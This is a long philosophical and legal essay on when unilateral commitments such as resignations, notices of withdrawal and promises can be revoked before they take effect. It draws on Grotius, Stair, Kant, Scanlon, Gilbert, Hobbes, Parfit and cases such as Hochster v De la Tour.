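# Whether unilateral prospective commitments can be revoked before they take effect

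## Communication, effect and revocation: the three moments and the possible cut-off points

A unilateral prospective commitment is a statement by one party, acting alone, that it will do or stop doing something at a later time. Employees give notice, tenants end leases, states leave treaties, and companies promise to phase out a product. Weeks or years can pass between the announcement and the change, and the party may change its mind in the meantime. Philosophers, legislators and courts disagree about when it can still take the statement back without anyone else's consent.

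Suppose an employee hands in her notice on a Monday, with her last working day four weeks off, and by Thursday she regrets it. She is still working and being paid, and her employer has not yet looked for a replacement. CSP, the British physiotherapists' professional body and trade union, advises its members that she needs the employer's agreement to withdraw her resignation, unless she spoke in the heat of the moment and took the words back at once, or her words were unclear. She therefore loses the power to decide almost four weeks before she loses the job, so something other than the end of the job must explain why she loses it.

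### The three moments

Communication occurs when a statement reaches its addressee or, if it is addressed to the public, when it is published. A letter can reach someone who has not read it. A German judgment, available in English from the University of Texas School of Law, follows a rule from the Reichsgericht, formerly Germany's highest civil court. Under that rule, a declaration reaches a distant addressee when he could normally be expected to learn of it, given his own arrangements for receiving post. If he collects his mail from a post office locker, a letter reaches him on the day it is ready there, provided he would normally collect it that day. Without a rule like this, an addressee could delay communication by not opening his mail.

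Effect is the moment when the announced change happens. For the employee, it is the end of her last working day. It may come on a set date or on a trigger, which is an event with no set date. It can also pass without anyone acting on it. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Ms E Butcher v Surrey County Council*, an employee's leaving date passed while she kept working, assuming, by her account, that her resignation had been "paused". Almost a month later, the council decided that she had resigned and had to leave. Her lawyers argued on appeal that a resignation can be withdrawn by conduct as well as by express words.

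Revocation cancels a statement after it has been communicated but before it takes effect. The philosopher Caponetto's account of retraction in *Actually, Scratch That!* covers it. On her view, a retraction is a speech act that ends the normative effects of an earlier one, meaning the duties and rights it created. She describes retraction as retrospective but not retroactive, because the duties end when the retraction is made but did exist until then. A retraction also does not reverse what the first statement caused. If an employer has already hired or turned down another applicant because of a resignation, the employee's change of mind does not undo that decision.

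Caponetto adds that the maker has to address the retraction to the right audience. Someone who promised to meet a friend at the airport cannot cancel the promise in private or by telling a third person. Some retractions need the audience's acceptance as well as its attention. She therefore explains what a revocation does but leaves open which kinds of statement the maker can revoke alone.

### Neighbouring acts

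Ordinary speech does not distinguish revocation from several other acts, and legal texts use the same words for different things. The clearest case is recall, which stops a statement before or as it reaches its addressee. Under section 130 of the German Civil Code, in the translation that Smits prints, a declaration to an absent person takes effect when it reaches him, unless "a revocation" reaches him earlier or at the same time. Here "revocation" means recall. The Vienna Convention on international sales uses "withdrawal" for the same act and, as Akseli explains, "revocation" only for an offer that has already arrived. Recall raises few difficulties, since nobody has yet had a chance to rely on the statement.

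In a release, the person who is owed a duty cancels it. Roth, in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, counts the promisee's special position to release the promisor among the distinctive features of promising. A promisor who needs a release cannot revoke alone, and much of the dispute about revocation is about whether he needs one.

Amendment changes a statement without withdrawing it. A firm that moves its closing date from September to December has amended its notice. Amendment can be hard to distinguish from retraction, because a firm that postpones every few months never closes, even though each postponement looks small. Caponetto also separates retraction from annulment, the finding that an apparently valid act was never valid. Part of the employee's heat-of-the-moment exception may be annulment, since words shouted in a quarrel may never have amounted to a resignation.

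An offer lapses without any further act if nobody accepts it in good time, under the German Civil Code provisions collected in *Title 3. Contract*. The law firm ADVANT Beiten, discussing a German case about two e-mails, distinguishes the period in which the recipient can accept an offer from the period in which the sender can revoke it, which ends on receipt. The court held that the first e-mail bound its sender once it had arrived, and that the second did not validly revoke the first.

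Breach, finally, is failing to do what a binding duty requires. A successful revocation leaves no duty to breach. If the revocation fails, the maker still has the duty and has announced that he will not perform it, and that announcement can itself count as a breach.

### Ending a duty and creating one

A resignation is a notice of withdrawal, which states that its maker will leave a relationship or end an obligation at a later date. A promise is an undertaking, by which its maker takes on a duty to act or abstain in the future. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, describes promising as communicating the intention of hereby undertaking an obligation. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), groups such acts under "normative powers", the abilities of people or institutions to impose or repeal duties, among other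 things, by acts intended to do so. An undertaking imposes a duty and a notice of withdrawal repeals one. A pledge, in the corporate sense, is an undertaking that a company publishes, whether or not a court would enforce it.

Revocation can therefore preserve an obligation or remove one. An employee who revokes her resignation must still come to work, while a manufacturer that revokes a promise to leave a market is free to stay in it.

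This gives some reason to be more lenient about revoking notices. Revoking a notice preserves an arrangement that both sides once agreed to, while revoking an undertaking deprives someone of what they were promised. But the strength of this reason depends on the facts. If the employer has already hired a successor, the employee's return leaves it with two people for one post, and its earlier agreement to employ her does not solve that problem.

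### Binding now, due later

The phrase "before it takes effect" may mean "before it binds" or "before performance is due". These can be different times, because a duty can bind today even if its performance is not due until next year.

The difference is clearest with debts. In *Alexander v. Follet* (Midpage), a commissioner had apparently rejected a claim against an insolvent estate because it depended on a contingency. The court disagreed because the debtor already owed the money, even though the payment date was uncertain. It called this *debitum in praesenti, solvendum in futuro*, a present debt to be paid in the future, and contrasted it with a demand under which no debt or duty exists until some event happens.

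The best-known case about changing one's mind in the interval is English. According to Quimbee's *Hochster v. De la Tour*, De la Tour engaged Hochster in April 1852 as a courier for a trip starting on 1 June. On 11 May De la Tour wrote that he had changed his mind, and on 22 May Hochster sued. On the second reading of the phrase, De la Tour had cancelled in time, since no work was due for another three weeks, but the Court of Queen's Bench found for Hochster. Mitchell (2008), in *Hochster v De La Tour (1853)*, calls the resulting rule simple and radical: when one party to a contract tells the other that he will not perform, the other may treat himself as excused and sue at once.

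The headnote in vLex's *Albert Hochster v Edgar Frederick De la Tour* distinguishes a mere intention to break the contract, which De la Tour might still abandon, from a renunciation he had communicated, on which Hochster was entitled to act. In the judgment, *Hochster v De La Tour*, the court found it strange that a man who had absolutely renounced a contract would complain that "an opportunity is not left to him of changing his mind".

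De la Tour thus changed his mind about the contract, and the court would not let him insist on time to reverse that decision. His letter was itself an announcement about the future, so the question of whether it could be revoked also arises. Under *Frost v Knight* (1872), the innocent party must clearly and unequivocally accept the repudiation to end the contract. If he instead waits for the day of performance, he keeps the contract alive for the other side's benefit as well as his own.

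The American contracts scholar Samuel Williston objected to suing before the due date. In *The Law Of Contracts*, he argues that someone who promises to pay money or deliver goods on a future day promises only to be ready on that day. If so, nothing the promisor announces beforehand can be a breach. But this objection concerns only the date of the breach, so it does not establish that the promisor may cancel. The promisor could still have to deliver when the day comes. Hochster had a contract to which both sides had agreed, so these cases can't prove when a purely one-sided undertaking becomes binding. It might bind later than a contract does, or never.

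### The four cut-off points

A cut-off point is the moment after which the maker can no longer revoke alone. There are four candidates:

- receipt, when the statement reaches its addressee;
- acceptance, when the addressee agrees to it;
- reliance, when someone changes position because they counted on it;
- effect, when the announced change happens.

The three moments fall on different dates in this invented example. A manufacturer supplies a customer with a machine part under an open-ended agreement. The manufacturer must fill the customer's orders, the customer must buy at least a hundred parts a month, and either may end the agreement by notice. On 1 March the manufacturer announces that it will stop selling the part on 1 September. On 1 May the customer, which has not replied, re-tools its machines to take a rival's part. On 1 July the manufacturer revokes its announcement.

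| Cut-off point | When the power to revoke alone ends | Does the revocation of 1 July work? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 1 March | No; the customer would have to agree |
| Acceptance | When the customer agrees, which it has not done | Yes |
| Reliance | 1 May | No, against this customer |
| Effect | 1 September | Yes |

If the revocation is effective, the customer must keep buying a hundred parts a month for machines that no longer use them. Otherwise, the agreement ends on 1 September and the manufacturer loses a buyer it now wants to keep.

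If the cut-off is receipt, everyone can find the date. The customer can plan from 1 March without having to prove that it acted on the commitment. But the manufacturer can no longer revoke, even by a second letter on 2 March, when revocation would have harmed nobody.

Acceptance suits offers, which invite an answer, but fits notices poorly. A party with a right to leave does not need the other's agreement, so the customer had no reason to reply, yet under an acceptance rule its silence counts against it. The re-tooling could count as acceptance by conduct, but acceptance would then fall on 1 May and the rule would give the same result as a reliance rule.

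The reliance rule follows the harm most closely, but it can make the same announcement revocable against some customers and not others. A second customer that received the same letter and did nothing has no complaint on 1 July, so the manufacturer can revoke against that customer but not against the first. The manufacturer may not know which customers have prepared, because a firm rarely hears when its customers re-tool. A court using this rule would have to decide how much preparation is enough and whether the customer was reasonable to prepare so early.

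A cut-off at the moment of effect leaves the manufacturer the most freedom to revoke. Until 1 September it is still selling the part, so on this view there is nothing yet to undo. But the customer bears the whole risk of relying on the announcement, so a careful customer would put off re-tooling until the last moment, which defeats much of the purpose of six months' notice.

The four answers for these dates are the same if the announcement is an undertaking. Suppose there is no supply agreement, and the manufacturer promises a small competitor that it will leave the market on 1 September. The competitor re-tools on 1 May to make the part itself. If the manufacturer successfully revokes the promise on 1 July, it can go on selling, and the competitor has paid for machines to serve a market it must share.

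### When a trigger replaces the date

Now suppose the manufacturer announces on 1 March that it will stop selling the part once yearly orders fall below a thousand. Receipt still occurs on 1 March, acceptance still occurs when the customer replies, and reliance still occurs on 1 May if the customer re-tools then, though it is harder to say whether re-tooling was sensible when sales might have continued for ten years. Only the fourth cut-off point, effect, no longer has a fixed date. If the manufacturer may revoke until the commitment takes effect, it may revoke until orders fall below a thousand, which could happen next month or never.

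Because the manufacturer sees its own order book, it can leave the announcement standing while orders are high and the promise requires nothing of it, then revoke when orders fall to 1,050. A promise with a fixed date can also be revoked late, but everyone knows the date. With a trigger, the promisor may be the only one who knows how close it is, and may be able to influence it or decide whether it has occurred. Promises by AI developers to pause at a capability threshold have this form.

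Some triggers are certain to happen and only their date is unknown, while others may never happen. In a passage from *Barnett v. Eastman* reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company, the English judge Day held that a debt requires a time for payment which, although future, "will certainly arrive". A death meets that test, but a fall in orders does not. Where the event may never happen, the *Alexander* court's reasoning suggests that no duty exists yet, so the maker may seem free to cancel.

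*Frost v Knight* is evidence against that inference. According to the plaintiff's account in a newspaper report headed *The English Mail*, Josiah Knight promised to marry Mary Frost if she waited until his father died, and after some delay she agreed. He broke off the engagement while his father was still alive. Frost won her claim, and the case extends the rule about early renunciation to contingent obligations. Knight could no longer call off the engagement without liability, even though he did not yet have to marry her.

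How far the case reaches is open to argument. The promisor's father was certain to die, even if the couple might not both live to see it, so the trigger was of the milder kind. Williston would also treat marriage promises separately because an engagement, unlike an ordinary promise to deliver goods, immediately creates a status and imposes duties about conduct before the wedding. Frost had also agreed to wait, whereas a manufacturer whose customers never answered its announcement has made no such bargain with them. Whether the announcement binds the manufacturer before anyone accepts it is a separate question.

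## Philosophical arguments on whether a promise binds before anyone accepts it

Writers have disagreed since at least the sixteenth century about whether a promise binds its maker before anyone accepts it. Several Spanish theologians held that it does. The Flemish Jesuit Leonardus Lessius answered that a promisor agrees to be bound only if the promise is accepted. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius also required acceptance in *On Promises*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace, and later writers carried the requirement into many European legal systems.

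### Acceptance as part of a transfer

Grotius begins by distinguishing three ways of speaking about the future. In the first, a person merely reports what he now intends. If the report is sincere, he does no wrong merely by changing his mind, though the circumstances of the change can deserve blame. In the second, he shows a firm resolution to stand by his words. This puts him under a duty but, as with duties of compassion and gratitude, gives nobody a right to make him perform. In the third, he also shows that he means to give the other person a right, and so makes a perfect promise.

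Grotius compares a perfect promise to a transfer of property. The promisor gives away a thing or, if he promises to act, a portion of his liberty. Nobody can transfer a house to someone who does not take it, so Grotius concludes that a promise conveys no right until the promisee accepts it. Before then, the promisor may revoke it "without the imputation of injustice or levity".

On this view, a prior request counts as acceptance. If a small competitor asked the manufacturer in February to leave the market, the manufacturer's promise on 1 March to leave on 1 September binds at once. If the competitor did not ask and has not replied, the manufacturer can revoke on 1 July, unless the competitor's re-tooling in May amounted to acceptance. The promisor does not always have to hear of the acceptance. Grotius presumes that he does when both sides take on duties, but not when the promise is a gift,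 so someone who promises a gift can lose the power to revoke without knowing it.

The same reasoning applies to promises made through an envoy. If the envoy only carries the promisor's words, the promisor can revoke the promise before it is accepted, even if the envoy has not heard of the revocation. If the promisor has commissioned the envoy to make the promise in the envoy's own name, a revocation the envoy does not know about is void, because the promise depended on the envoy's will.

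The comparison with property is weaker than it looks. A house exists before its owner gives it away, but the competitor had no right to the manufacturer's departure until the manufacturer promised it. The manufacturer seems to create the right, and rules about transferring things may not apply to creating them. Theodor Schmalz, a German jurist, complained in 1792 that natural lawyers had confused accepting a promise with physically taking hold of a thing. Grotius could reply that the promisor transfers part of their liberty, which existed before the promise. But the competitor receives a new claim against the manufacturer, not the manufacturer's freedom to trade.

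Without the analogy, the best argument for requiring acceptance is Lessius's claim that promisors mean to be bound only if the other side agrees. This is often true, but it is harder to show that it must be true of every promisor.

### Binding oneself alone

James Dalrymple, Viscount Stair, the Scottish judge who wrote *Institutions of the Law of Scotland* (1681), cited Grotius more often than he cited any other jurist, but disagreed with him on whether a promise binds before anyone accepts it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Six things you should know about Stair's theory of contract law* (2023), Stair took his own approach, guided by the needs of commerce and equity, and Calvinism also shaped his account of contract.

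MacQueen's *It's in the Post*, a history of contracting at a distance in Scotland, sets out the view of the will behind Stair's position. On this view, desire is an inclination towards something, and resolution is a settled purpose to do it. Of desire, resolution and engagement, only engagement binds a person, because by engaging himself he gives someone else "a power of exaction", which he can do alone.

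Stair agreed that some statements bind only once they are accepted. An offer contains acceptance as a condition, so it stays "imperfect and ambulatory" and in the offeror's power until the other person accepts, and it lapses if the offeror dies first. A promise is "simple and pure" and contains no such condition. This distinction is a good reply to Lessius because it lets a person choose between binding himself now with a promise and keeping his freedom until he gets an answer by making an offer.

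One objection is that people shouldn't acquire rights without agreeing to them. Suppose a man promises to wait ten years for a woman who has told him to leave her alone. Stair answers that she can reject the right, which then returns to the promisor. If she says nothing, the promise still binds him, whereas under an acceptance rule he would be free to revoke it. Stair's rule therefore puts the burden of speaking on people who want nothing to do with a promise. That burden is real but usually small, and the rule protects someone who needs a week to answer from having the promise withdrawn on the third day.

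The Spanish theologian Luis de Molina took an intermediate position, though Stair cited him as an ally, apparently copying the reference from Grotius without checking it. Molina accepted that civil courts would not as a rule enforce an unaccepted promise. But he thought that, apart from such laws, the promisor had to tell the beneficiary about the promise and perform it if the beneficiary accepted. Scholars disagree about how much this commits him to. If it means that the promisor must keep the promise open for an answer, the manufacturer could not revoke on 2 March, when the competitor had hardly opened the letter, but perhaps could after four months of silence.

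Stair's position survives in Scots law. *Unilateral Promises*, which compares the Scottish rule with two sets of European model rules, describes the Scottish rule as significantly wider than that of most other European systems, which either recognise only limited kinds of unilateral promise or require acceptance. Under one of the model sets, the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a unilateral undertaking binds if its maker intended it to be legally binding without acceptance. This test is close to Stair's, and it makes the argument about the particular promisor's intention rather than the general nature of promises.

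### Two wills, or one will and a listener

Immanuel Kant argues in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) that a promise must be accepted to bind. If I merely give up a right, it does not become yours, and you cannot take control of my choices by your own decision. Only a will that we share can move something from me to you, so a promisor cannot bind himself without acceptance, even if he sincerely wishes to.

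Kant saw that requiring acceptance creates a problem of timing. However short the interval between promise and answer, the promisor is still free to regret his promise during it, and the other person might say that he is not bound by his answer either. *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* quotes Kant's image for a transfer, in which the object belongs to both parties for a moment, just as a thrown stone at the top of its path can be seen as rising and falling at once. Kant's solution for contracts is that reason represents the two declarations as one common act, even though one follows the other in time.

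The idea that both wills are united outside time explains why a promisor loses the power to revoke when the promisee accepts, but it does little to establish exactly when the power is lost. If the promisee posts an acceptance on Monday and the promisor posts a revocation on Tuesday, the idea doesn't determine which one counts.

In *The Apriori Foundations of the Civil Law* (1913), the German phenomenologist Adolf Reinach returned to the view that the promisor's will alone can create the obligation, but he required the promisee to hear and understand the promise. He classed promising with commanding and asking as "social acts", which need someone to hear them, whereas a resolution can stay inside one's head. The claim and the duty exist as soon as the promisee has understood the promise, and acceptance is necessary only if the promisor made it a condition. After that, the promisor can revoke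 only if something further, such as a grant from the promisee, gives him the power.

MacQueen notes that Stair did not say whether an engagement must reach the other person, a question that mattered in *Countess of Dunmore v Alexander* (1830). Betty Alexander wanted to leave Lady Agnew's service, and Lady Agnew wrote to ask the Countess of Dunmore whether she needed a servant. The Countess replied asking Lady Agnew to engage Betty, then wrote again to withdraw. Lady Agnew forwarded both letters, the second by express, and they reached Betty together. The Court of Session held by three to one that there was no contract. The majority reasoned mainly from Lady Agnew's position as go-between. Lord Newton, who had heard the case at the earlier stage, worried about a rule that would bind people to intentions they had formed only in their minds, or to an acceptance they had written but not sent.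 He concluded that either side could withdraw until its statement reached the other.

His worry is a good reason to prefer Reinach's view to the view that people are bound as soon as they make up their minds. It is not a reason to prefer Reinach's view to Kant's, because the Countess was negotiating a contract and withdrew before Betty had heard anything.

### Power, assurance and joint commitment

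Recent philosophers have mostly asked why promises bind, but their answers also affect when a promise becomes binding. Raz, in "Promises and Obligations" (1977), and Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), treat promising as the use of a normative power. In their accounts, a promise needs a speaker and an audience but no reply, so the most natural cut-off for revoking it is when the audience receives it. Owens argues that the power serves people's interest in having authority over what others do, which is different from an interest in knowing what they will do. When the manufacturer promises to leave, the competitor gains the authority to decide whether it leaves.

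If the competitor objects to being given this authority unasked, they can give it up the day they receive it by releasing the promisor. A theorist who still finds that too much of an imposition can make acceptance a condition for using the power to promise, which is compatible with Raz's account. The simplest answer on the normative-power view is therefore that a promise binds on receipt, though the view doesn't prove this.

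T. M. Scanlon tries to explain promises without a special power. His Principle F, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies when several things are true of two people, A and B:

- A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something unless B consents to A's not doing it.
- A knows that B wants to be assured of this, aims to provide the assurance, and has good reason to believe he has done so.
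- B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions, A intends B to know it and knows that B does, and B knows this too.

Then A must do the thing unless B consents otherwise or there is some special justification.

Principle F doesn't require B to have spent money or changed plans. Scanlon covers those losses with a separate rule, Principle L, under which someone who has led another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent significant loss. A timely warning can satisfy Principle L but not Principle F, because B wanted the thing itself and not a chance to prepare for its absence. If the competitor reads the manufacturer's letter in early March, wants the assurance and believes it, the manufacturer loses the power to revoke then, about two months before the competitor relies on the letter by re-tooling.

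The result is awkward when the promisee does not believe the promise. A manufacturer with a record of broken promises may fail to assure anyone, and so would be freer to revoke than an honest one. Scanlon can say that such a manufacturer still violates other principles, for instance by trying to manipulate the competitor. That is plausible, but it only explains why the competitor could complain of manipulation, and the competitor seems to have a right that the manufacturer leave.

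Margaret Gilbert makes this point about the promisee's right in criticizing Scanlon. She argues in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006) and other works that a promise is a joint commitment, in which two people together commit themselves to a decision about what one of them will do. Each must openly express readiness to be committed, and each must know that the other has done so. Neither can then rescind the commitment alone, unless both understood from the start that one of them could.

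On Gilbert's view, a promisor can revoke until the promisee accepts, although a nod or an earlier request may count as acceptance. One difficulty is that a promisee can ordinarily release the promisor without the promisor's consent, which looks like one party rescinding alone. Gilbert can reply that the promisee is waiving a right to performance, and that after the waiver nobody can complain if the promisor does nothing.

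Unanswered promises are harder for Gilbert to explain. Suppose a friend leaves you a message promising to feed your cat while you are abroad, though you hadn't asked her to. You hear the message but board your flight without replying, and an hour later she changes her mind. Many people would think that she still has to feed the cat, or at least find someone else to do it. On Gilbert's view, there is no joint commitment yet. Gilbert could appeal to the harm of misleading you, but then the duty comes from something like Scanlon's principles.

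The idea that a promise needs both parties' agreement may owe some of its appeal to contracts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, the American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* defines a contract as a promise or set of promises that the law enforces or recognises as a duty, and defines offer and acceptance in terms of an exchange of promises. In an exchange, it makes sense for each side to stay free until the other is bound. For example, a manufacturer that offers to leave a market for a fee does not intend to leave without being paid. This reason for requiring acceptance does not apply when the promisor asks for nothing in return.

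### "It is not due yet"

Even if the promise is now binding, however it became so, the manufacturer may still argue that it can revoke in July. Its argument would be that it has no duty yet, because it does not have to do anything until September, and so it breaks no duty by changing its mind.

A duty can bind before its performance is due, as a debt payable next year does. The competitor could release the manufacturer from its duty in July, which would make no sense if the duty began only on the due date. The manufacturer could also wrong the competitor in July, for example by signing a five-year supply contract that made leaving impossible. Kant makes the related point that a promisee is already richer for having the promise, even though he does not yet have the thing promised.

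None of the modern accounts lets a promisor revoke a promise merely because its date is distant. The power to take on duties does not include the power to cancel them. Under Scanlon's Principle F, the promisor needs the promisee's consent to be released, and under Gilbert's account, a promise is a joint commitment that only both parties together can undo.

A more careful defender of revocation might say that the manufacturer's duty was only to leave in September *or* to announce beforehand that it would not. That commitment is coherent, and the warning would give the competitor some benefit, but it is not what the manufacturer announced. Kant considers a donor who promises a gift and regrets it before the time to deliver. He grants that the donor may well have supposed himself free to change his mind, but argues that a court should still hold him to an accepted promise unless he expressly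 reserved that freedom, since judges could hardly work if they had to guess at unspoken reservations.

The argument reaches the right conclusion if the manufacturer never promised. If it only reported an intention to close the line in September, it can change the plan, though it may have to warn a customer that it knows is about to spend money. If it offered to leave for a fee, it can withdraw until the competitor accepts. The due date does not affect either result, since a person who has only offered to mow a lawn this minute can also withdraw before the neighbour answers.

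The argument is more tempting when a commitment has a trigger, because performance may never fall due. Stair distinguishes a condition on the performance from a condition on the obligation itself. "We hereby promise to stop selling this part if orders fall below a thousand" creates a duty now, and the orders determine whether and when the manufacturer must act on it. "If orders fall below a thousand, we will consider committing ourselves to stop" creates no duty to stop, so the manufacturer can abandon the plan. Real announcements often fall between these wordings, and the parties must then dispute what the announcement meant.

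Grotius adds that a promisor who controls the condition must make every effort to fulfil it. He is discussing promises of things not yet in the promisor's power. Someone who promises a horse he does not own, for example, should try to buy it. The rule fits the order book less well, because read literally it would require the manufacturer to drive away its own customers. A narrower duty seems right, under which the manufacturer may go on selling as usual but should not buy its own parts to keep orders above a thousand.

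He also releases some promisors because of a mistake. In a case he takes from Cicero, a father hears that his son is dead and promises his property to his nephew, but the news proves false. The father is free because his promise rested on the supposed death, though a promisor who failed to check the facts must make good any damage. This differs from revocation, though the two are easily confused, because the release depends on what the father assumed when he promised. He would be free even if he still wanted to disinherit his son and only regretted choosing the nephew. A manufacturer whose forecasts were merely too pessimistic would have to show that its promise depended on them.

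### Promises to the public

When a manufacturer makes a promise in a letter to a competitor, the competitor can accept it, refuse it or release the manufacturer from it. It isn't obvious who can do any of these things if the manufacturer puts the same words on its website and addresses them to "the public".

The problem is smaller when the public has an organised body to act for it. According to the *Digest*, Roman law enforced some promises to towns even if the town had not accepted them. A man who promised a town a building in return for public office had to provide it. If he promised for no such reason, he had to finish the building only if he had begun work on it. Grotius acknowledges that the civil law upholds promises to the state without any request or formal acceptance, but he does not think this contradicts his rule about what conveys a right by nature. A town also has a council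 that could later release the promisor, while the readers of a website have no such body.

A promisee need not be named. "I will pay whoever holds this note" picks out one person, even if the promisor never learns who it is, and a public offer of reward works in a similar way, but "We promise the public" picks out nobody in particular. Even Stair's view, which may seem the most favorable to such promises because it does not require acceptance, still needs an identifiable promisee. This is because his engagement gives a power of exaction to *another*.

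One answer is that the firm makes its promise to everyone who hears it. This fits Reinach's view, on which each hearer would have a claim. It also fits Scanlon's, but only for hearers who wanted the assurance and believed it, such as a town's residents when a factory promises to stop using a solvent. It fits Gilbert's less well because, although her joint commitments can include very large groups, the members must openly express their readiness to join, and silently reading a press release is weak evidence of that.

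If every hearer has a claim, however, the firm needs a release from every hearer, and it will never find them all. One stubborn reader in another country could keep the promise in force even after all the residents had asked the firm to drop it. A defender can reply that each person releases only his own claim, and that the claim of someone with nothing at stake weighs little. That makes breaking the promise easier to justify, but it doesn't give the firm a power to revoke it.

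The alternative is that a promise to no one in particular is not a promise. It might be a report of policy, which the firm may change. But many public statements sound firmer than that, and they better fit the second of Grotius's three ways of speaking, in which the speaker binds himself to stand by his words but nobody acquires a right to performance. Philosophers would usually call this a vow. Since nobody holds a right, nobody else can release the firm, so either it is bound forever or it can release itself. It is hard to believe that a bakery that vowed to stay open on Sundays must do so forever, but if it can release itself whenever it likes, the vow adds nothing to a report of its plans.

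A unilateral promise may be like a debt of gratitude, which a person cannot cancel at will but which other reasons can outweigh. A bakery that vowed to open on Sundays could then take back its vow if the extra day was exhausting its staff, but not if it had merely grown bored. The weakness of this view is that the bakery judges whether its own reasons are good enough. Promises to oneself raise the same problem, because the only person who could grant the release is the one who wants it.

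## Philosophical arguments on releasing oneself and taking back what one said

The bakery that vowed to open on Sundays made its vow alone, and nobody else can lift it. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that anyone in this position is not bound at all. His example is a sovereign, who can repeal any law that troubles him and so, Hobbes thinks, was never subject to it: "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes then extends the point to everyone, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes at length. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

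1. A person who is bound only to himself can release himself whenever he likes, because whoever can bind can release.
2. A person who can be free whenever he likes is free already.
3. So a person who is bound only to himself is not bound.

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer used a version of this argument against all duties to oneself. He thought a "promise" to oneself was only a firm resolution. But the argument applies to more than promises to oneself. If the second premise is true, a commitment never binds its maker if he may revoke it at will, even before he revokes it.

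### Bound until released

Most philosophers who reject the conclusion deny the first premise. They hold that people cannot waive what they owe themselves, such as self-respect. This helps little with promises, which are the standard example of something a person can waive. Paul Schofield's version comes closer to covering them. He argues that a young smoker owes it to her sixty-year-old self to stop, and that she can't release herself now because she does not yet occupy that later point of view. Muñoz objects in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* that, by this reasoning, she could not agree to have her wisdom teeth out either, since the discomfort also comes later.

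Muñoz accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He follows the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who replied to Hobbes that the sovereign is bound by a law until he repeals it. Until then the sovereign is not free, though he cannot complain of being unfree. Muñoz takes two further examples from Kyle Fruh. A student who can drop a class must still attend until she signs the form, and a door can be locked even if it would unlock as soon as someone tried it.

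Muñoz also tests the second premise as a principle of logic. If ◊p means "p is permissible", the premise becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, which means that if it is permissible to make p permissible, then p is already permissible. Suppose Carol owns a bicycle and her neighbour is allowed to ask for it. He may ride it to work if he asks and she agrees. If he never asks, the ride is not permissible, even though he could have made it so by asking, and the principle is therefore false.

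Fruh's *The Power to Promise Oneself* (2014) argues that any theory of promising should cover promises with only one party. This is awkward for theories on which promises bind because of a social practice or the expectations they raise, and Fruh thinks normative-power theories may do better. Dannenberg's *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others* (2015) is harder to place. It argues that a self-promise binds through an activity of the will that protects the person's values. Dannenberg therefore seems to reject the second premise too, since a person's will could bind her in this way while she remained able to stop.

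The bakery's owners are bound by their vow until they take it back. If they do so on Saturday, they can stay shut on Sunday without breaking it. But they break it if they simply don't turn up, even though they could have cancelled it the day before.

### Whether a duty one can cancel gives any reason to act

Muñoz grants that a baker who can cancel her vow at any moment never has to give up a lie-in to keep it. He thinks an easily waived duty gives a person no reason to do the required act, only a reason not to neglect it while the duty stands. He compares this to promising to pick up a friend from the airport when the friend would gladly release him. Because he could phone and be released, he thinks the promise gives him no reason to make the drive. His argument relies on a principle he calls Stability: the force of a reason against doing something cannot depend on one's not doing it.

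Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, also denies the second premise but thinks Muñoz concedes too much. He describes a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocks it, and who then blames himself. The blame makes little sense unless the painter had good reason to keep the painting. Schaab's reply about the airport is even better. He argues that the driver's promise lapses only if he phones first, so a driver who stays at home without phoning has broken it.

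Whether this reply carries over to promises to oneself depends on how hard it is to release oneself. If someone who promised herself to get up early is released as soon as she decides to stay in bed, nobody can break such a promise. Schaab answers that releasing oneself is difficult. He cites Yuliya Kanygina's view that it takes reflective endorsement. On this view, a scientist who weighs the risks before injecting herself with an experimental drug has waived her duty not to harm herself, but a medical student who does it out of bravado has not. On Schaab's own view, the duty can belong to a role. Someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't waive that duty merely because he would like to play video games. Both conditions are plausible, but the person who has to judge whether they are met is the same person who wants to be released.

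The difficulty is smaller when the duty is owed to somebody else. In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, Molina (2023) argues that some duties can be ended by either side, whereas only the promisee can release someone from a promise. Molina calls duties of the first kind "commitments" in a special sense. For example, someone who joins a political party owes it loyalty and deserves blame for plotting against it, but she can end the duty by telling the party that she is leaving. A company that reserves a right to amend its published policy may be taking on a commitment of this kind.

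Leaving can still wrong people on Molina's account. If the member resigns mid-campaign to join the opponents, her former comrades may resent it and demand an explanation, though they can no longer demand her loyalty. Molina also requires the addressee to take up the claim at the start, so his account does not show that an unanswered statement binds anyone. But it does show how a duty can be both real and revocable. The member must announce her departure to end her duty, and until then she is not free to act as if she had left.

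### Giving the key to someone else

A person who distrusts his later judgment can give up the power to revoke a commitment on his own. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should regard the man who asks "only as his corrupted later self". She agrees, and in Futility Closet's account of the story, *Persons and Promises* (2016), his ideals do fade.

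The document by itself is enough to escape Hobbes's argument, which applies only to a person bound to himself alone. The husband can't free himself whenever he likes, because he needs his wife's consent, which he may not get. But she might give it out of affection or to keep the peace at home, so he also wants her to promise to refuse.

That promise is less secure than the document because she made it to her husband, and a promisee can release the promisor. In middle age he can therefore tell her that he releases her, which indirectly brings back Hobbes's problem. To block this, she has to believe that the man now asking is not the man she promised, as her young husband told her to believe. Parfit suggests that she might feel bound to the young man she married, and that nothing her husband now says could release her from that loyalty.

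Even if the release works, it only permits her to consent. She can still refuse, so the young man has at least made sure that his older self must persuade someone who knew him when he signed.

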